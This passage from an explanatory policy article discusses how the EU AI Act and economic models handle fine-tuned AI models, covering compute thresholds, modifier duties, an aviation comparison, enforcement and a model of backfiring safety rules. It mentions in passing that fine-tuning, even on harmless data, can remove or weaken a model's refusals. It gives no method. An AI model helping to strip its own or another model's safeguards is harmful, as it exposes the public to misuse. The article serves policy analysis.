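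Under the guidelines, one third is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the change was significant, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. It could therefore decide that a company that used little compute to strip the refusals from a powerful model had become the provider of the modified model. But the Commission's own FAQ is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. A company that reads this and knows its fine-tune used 1% of the original training compute has little reason to investigate further.

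For small changes, the duty to check for risks therefore stays mostly with the original developer. The Commission thinks developers can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, so it presumably expects them to consider those of smaller ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. However, the duty to evaluate applies only to models with systemic risk. If someone lightly fine-tunes a less powerful model, the Act's model rules don't require anyone to check whether it still refuses harmful requests. The maker of a high-risk product would have to consider the product's risks, but not before December 2027.

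Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want to keep a compute threshold but add a check on whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They would also have the original developer run standard tests on the base model and the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, a tester can give both versions the same prompt to see whether a fault was already in the base model.

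This is a good procedure, but its results need careful interpretation. Hacker and Holweg think that if the base model behaves well under standard tests, it is reasonable to attribute a fault to the modifier's changes or use of the model. That will often be right. But a model that stops refusing harmful requests after a little harmless training arguably had a weakness to begin with, which the standard tests would have missed because they were run before any fine-tuning.

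### Three ways to deal with modified models

Williams and colleagues examined governments' wider options: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to guard against modifications, or relying on liability law and voluntary guidance. The options can be combined, and each has a serious weakness.

Regulating modifiers would let the authorities act against whoever made the dangerous change. Well-meaning companies would also know what they should check. Even a simple duty to register would help regulators learn who is modifying models and how. But the law would then cover a very large and varied group, including startups that might leave the market or ignore the rules. Some modifiers might also be unable to find the faults they have caused.

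Original developers could reduce the risk from modifications by vetting customers who want to fine-tune a model, restricting what they can change, and telling them which changes are dangerous. They could also leave a safety margin in their own risk assessments. Many already claim to do some of this. But a developer might protect itself by forbidding modifications altogether or by watching its customers too closely. A company could also get around restrictions on its own training by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. Many of the precautions are impractical for models with open weights, where the developer has no customers to vet.

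Guidance is easy to issue, but companies can easily ignore it. Liability law does not require detailed rules in advance, and it places little burden on companies that cause no harm. But the injured person would have to prove that the modifier or the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, usually with much less information than either company has. Hacker and Holweg argue that under the EU's revised product liability rules, a company that substantially modifies a model becomes a manufacturer and may be liable for its defects. If courts agree, modifiers would have a stronger reason to test, whether or not the AI Act requires it.

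Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. They say any law that makes original developers reduce the risks from their models should also make them consider how others might modify those models. They also want governments to watch for harm from modified models in the meantime, and to regulate some modifiers if the guidance and the developers' duties are not enough.

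The order is reasonable, but the trigger could come late. Williams and colleagues themselves found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. If so, evidence could remain scarce even as the harm grew.

They also sketch a test for deciding which modifiers to regulate, limited to those who modify models that the law already covers. A modifier would have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. Signs of such a risk would include a warning from the original developer, a much higher score on dangerous tasks or the use of a lot of compute. The modifier would have to register, and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken adequate precautions.

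Unlike the one-third indicator, this would catch someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals using little compute. But it might miss a company like the tutor's maker in Qi and colleagues' example, which doesn't realise that its harmless data has weakened the refusals. The original developer could largely fix this by warning everyone who fine-tunes its model that harmless data can weaken refusals, which would give them a reason to check.

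### The comparison with aircraft

Aviation regulators have long dealt with a similar problem, because airlines keep aircraft for decades and other companies design upgrades for them. As Williams and colleagues explain, an aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules, before anyone can use it commercially in the US or the EU. A company that wants to fit new winglets to save fuel must obtain a supplemental type certificate for the change. It must test and document how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, not just whether they are well made.

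Aviation regulators decide how closely to examine a change to an aircraft by its effect. A change is minor if it doesn't appreciably affect weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or similar characteristics. Major changes get more scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign of the flight control software may need a new certificate. The one-third rule instead measures how much work went into the modification, as if an aviation regulator compared the cost of new winglets with the cost of the aircraft.

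The comparison supports asking the modifier to test the complete modified model, starting from what the original developer has already established. Aviation's distinction between minor and major changes is harder to copy. Engineers can usually predict whether a new part will affect an aircraft's balance, but nobody can reliably predict from a fine-tuning dataset whether a model will still refuse harmful requests. An AI version would probably need a short safety test for every modification to decide which ones needed a longer test. The AI Act also has no equivalent of the original certificate, because it doesn't require a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release.

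### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers apply to a modifier once it counts as a provider. A recall might work better against Cursor than against Moonshot, because Cursor could remove Composer 2.5 from its own products, while Moonshot has published Kimi's weights.

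On August 24 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and has seen the process from their side.

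There appears to be no public case against a company for failing to recognise that a modification had made it a provider. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, so it may have raised the matter privately.

A modifier that misjudges its position could still be fined years later. The procedure for fines was in draft in October, and Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years. A company near the compute threshold would therefore be prudent to record its compute and how it estimated it.

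The AI Office has also opened a channel through which companies that build on other people's models can report a model provider that doesn't meet its obligations. The notes company could complain there if it couldn't get the required documentation from its model's developer. But developers of open-source models that carry no systemic risk are exempt from providing this documentation, so the company couldn't complain about one of them, even though it might need the information just as much.

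National authorities will do much of the supervision of finished products, and many have been slow to prepare. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

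## An economic model of what happens when only one party must meet a safety standard

A rule that makes one company do more safety work can lead another to do less. The AI Act's duties for builders of high-risk products don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe how model developers will respond. But legal scholars and economists have studied the general problem for decades, and in 2025 three researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon built a mathematical model of it for AI.

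### The party best placed to prevent an accident

American accident law has a well-developed version of the idea that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to take it. Courts traditionally decided whether someone had been negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts instead ask only which party was in the best position to make this comparison and act on it. That party would pay for the accident, and so would have a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, even if the court didn't know what those precautions were.

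They also showed how a badly designed rule encourages people to leave precautions to someone else. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the person who might cause it could prevent it for $5, while the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule, victims who had failed to take a worthwhile precaution got no compensation. The first person could therefore save the $5, knowing that the victim would either spend $50 or bear the loss. The victim would probably prevent the accident, but for $45 more than necessary.

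The test is easiest to apply when one party both understands the risk and can reduce it. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that these may be different parties, and say that the decision then requires weighing their relative advantages. With AI products, even the knowledge of the risk is divided between the developer and the company that sells the product. Deciding whether another week of testing is worth the money requires information from both, so whichever company a court chose would have only part of what it needed to decide.

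Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, distinguish six factors in deciding which party is best placed to bear a loss, including who can reduce the risk at the lowest cost and who can best absorb the loss. Different factors may favor different parties. For accidents in which neither party was careless, they find that dividing the loss sometimes works better than making one party bear all of it.

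Liability can fail even when one party could clearly prevent the accident more cheaply. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models parties that don't know each other's costs, and so can't predict which of them a court will hold responsible. If either takes care, both are less likely to face a claim, so each is tempted to rely on the other and both do too little. A fine for breaking a rule of conduct avoids this problem because a company must pay it whether or not an accident follows. The argument assumes an ideal regulator, for example one that industry hasn't captured, but it is still a good reason to prefer direct testing duties to liability alone when two companies could each run the same test. The regulator must then decide which company the duty should cover.

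### A developer, a specialist and a shared product

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine that decision. A version of their paper later appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Their model has a developer, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it and sells the product. The notes company would be a specialist. In the simplest version, events happen in this order:

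1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety from zero to b₀ and pays for that work.
4. The specialist raises safety from b₀ to b₁ and pays for the rest.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to b₁, and the companies share it.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

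Developer's profit = δ × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each company's work. Because the formulas square the amount of work, doubling the improvement quadruples its cost.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The specialist moves last. Each unit of safety it adds brings it half a unit of revenue but costs more than the one before. Its profit is highest if it adds 0.25 to whatever the developer has provided. The developer anticipates this and, because it faces the same revenue and costs, also provides 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 in costs and keeps 0.1875.

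Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies already achieve. The developer can then stop doing safety work, leaving the specialist to provide the whole 0.49, which costs 0.2401. The specialist's revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer has no costs and earns 0.245, about 31% more than before. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49, an effect that Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

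The table compares this with other rules, using the same formulas.

| Rule | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
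| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a weak floor for the specialist, between 0.375 and 0.5, can reduce safety by up to a quarter. A floor below 0.375 doesn't reduce safety, because the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping work. A floor above 0.5 raises safety even though it applies only to the specialist, and a floor of 1 achieves as much safety as the rule for both companies. But the developer then does just enough to keep the specialist in the market, so a specialist with slightly higher costs than expected would leave.

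A safety floor for the developer alone doesn't backfire in the model, but a floor above about 0.68 would cause the developer in this example to lose money and abandon the product.

Each company earns more with floors for both than with no rule. Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. A single company that trained the model and sold the product would keep all the revenue and would choose the levels in the last row. With stricter floors of 0.75 and 1.5, the product would be three times as safe as without a rule, and each company would still earn 0.1875.

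The companies can't achieve this with a promise alone. If the developer provided 0.5 because the specialist had promised to do the same, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it never provides the extra safety. A rule for both companies makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why some companies ask for regulation.

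A contract that specified each company's safety work might do the same, but the model includes only contracts that divide revenue. In practice, a small notes company probably couldn't dictate OpenAI's testing, and a company that downloads open weights may never negotiate with the developer.

The equal split makes the arithmetic simple, but in the paper's own example the companies choose the split after learning of the 0.49 floor. They choose the one that maximises their combined profit, which gives the developer 87.75% of the revenue. The developer then provides 0.245, almost as much as it would without a rule, and the specialist just breaks even, but safety still falls to 0.49. A specialist with any bargaining power would resist such a deal, so Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits under three bargaining rules, and found backfiring under all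 three.

### Why a weak rule can backfire

Laufer and colleagues prove that the example generalizes. For any costs of this squared form, and any split that gives both companies some of the revenue, there is a floor for the specialist that makes the product less safe than it would be without a rule. This floor is always below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway.

Without a floor, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, so each unit the developer cuts makes the product one unit less safe, and the developer loses its share of that revenue. A floor removes most of this penalty because the specialist has to make up any shortfall. Suppose the floor is a small amount ε below the usual level of safety. If the developer does nothing, it loses only δ × r × ε in revenue and saves the entire cost of its safety work. If the specialist can afford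 to do all the safety work, this is profitable for the developer whenever ε is less than δ × r / 4c₀.

In the worked example this limit is 0.125, so backfiring starts at a floor of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If the developer received only 20% of the revenue, backfiring would start at 0.45. A larger developer share therefore widens the range of floors that backfire. If the specialist can't afford to do everything, the developer provides just enough to keep the specialist in business. When the floor is just below the usual level, that is still less than the developer would have provided without a rule.

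A revised version of the paper lets both companies invest in performance as well as safety. Regulation still backfires if the market would reward some investment in both performance and safety, and improving one doesn't make the other too expensive. It can backfire even when the regulator sets a minimum for both companies, if the developer's minimum is too low to stop it from cutting back.

Regulators can easily write a weak rule by accident, because they often want requirements that companies can meet without much difficulty, and one way to get them is to copy what good companies already do. The California committee that called SB 1047 "not onerous" counted this in the bill's favour. SB 1047 applied to developers, where the model predicts no backfiring, but a similarly easy standard for deployers alone could backfire. Developers could profit from such a rule, which is a reason for some caution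 when they argue that governments should regulate only the uses of AI, though they may be right for other reasons.

### Tests that only one party can run

Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that policymakers should ask what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one will affect the others, rather than which single company is best positioned to prevent harm. The worked example supports this, because the choice of which company to regulate makes a large difference to safety even though the two have identical costs and so neither is better placed.

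However, the economic model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. This is reasonable for some tests. For example, both the developer and the notes company could check an AI model against a public set of harmful requests, and if the law required only the notes company to do it, the developer might stop. But the notes company can't test a version of Claude that hasn't had refusal training, and Anthropic can't compare a clinic's notes with its patients' records.

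A floor for the specialist's work no longer backfires if the two companies do separate kinds of safety work. Suppose only the developer can do one kind, only the specialist can do the other, and customers pay equally for both. Without a rule, each company still provides 0.25. If the regulator then sets a floor for the specialist's work, the developer has no reason to do less, because the specialist can't replace the missing work and the developer would lose revenue.

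If the product is only as safe as its weaker part, a strict rule for the specialist cannot make up for a careless developer. Requiring the specialist to do more than 0.25 adds to its costs without making the product safer. For tests that only one company can run, a regulator therefore has less reason to worry that the other will take advantage, and more reason to make sure that the duty falls on the company that can run them.

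The two kinds of work can also support each other, as when a developer warns toymakers about a known weakness in its model. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa distinguish between precautions that replace each other and those that make each other more effective. Laufer and colleagues' economic model leaves out precautions that make each other more effective, so it may understate the damage when a developer stops testing. The developer's customers also lose information that would have made their own tests cheaper.

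Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can't make the product less safe than the AI model it received. They acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can do this, as Qi and colleagues found even with harmless data. A rule for the developer alone is therefore less dependable than their economic model suggests, because an AI model could meet the standard at release and fail it after someone modifies it.

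### When safety doesn't pay

The product must also earn more money if it is safer. That is plausible for doctors' notes, because doctors will stop paying for software that keeps getting drugs wrong. It is much less plausible for the harms covered by SB 1047. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, and customers may pay nothing extra for a model that refuses to help. If safety brings in no revenue, neither company in the economic model does any safety work without a rule. A weak rule then can't backfire, because there is no safety work to cut. But a strict rule no longer makes the companies richer, so they would have good reason to oppose it even if it benefited everyone else.

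The proofs also assume only one specialist, whereas a large developer may have customers in hundreds of trades. Such a developer probably wouldn't abandon its general safety tests because of a weak standard for toys alone. A weak standard for every deployer would be more worrying. Laufer and colleagues give an illustration with three specialists, which could be in healthcare, law and finance. When the same minimum standard applies to all three, all three products become less safe. They leave open how competition between specialists or between developers would change the results. Competition between developers might limit backfiring, since a specialist that had to do all the safety work could switch to a developer that did more of it.

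Nobody appears to have measured the effect in the AI industry. Laufer says the model does not measure any existing law, and illustrates it with an imaginary rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might well relax their own checks, but the example is an analogy, not evidence that food suppliers have done so. A useful study would compare suppliers' spending on safety before and after a rule that applied only to their customers.

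The history of Composer 2 is at best indirect evidence. Neither Moonshot nor Cursor appears to have published misuse tests, and each may have left that testing to the other. But no law had set a safety standard for Cursor's product, so this can't be a case of regulation backfiring.

The AI Act may provide a better test of the economic model once its duties for high-risk products begin, since developers of AI models without systemic risk will still have no duty to look for dangers. If the standards for these products are weak, the economic model predicts that some developers will cut back on tests their customers could run instead. Researchers could check this by comparing the safety tests developers publish before and after the duties begin, although a developer might stop publishing tests it still runs.
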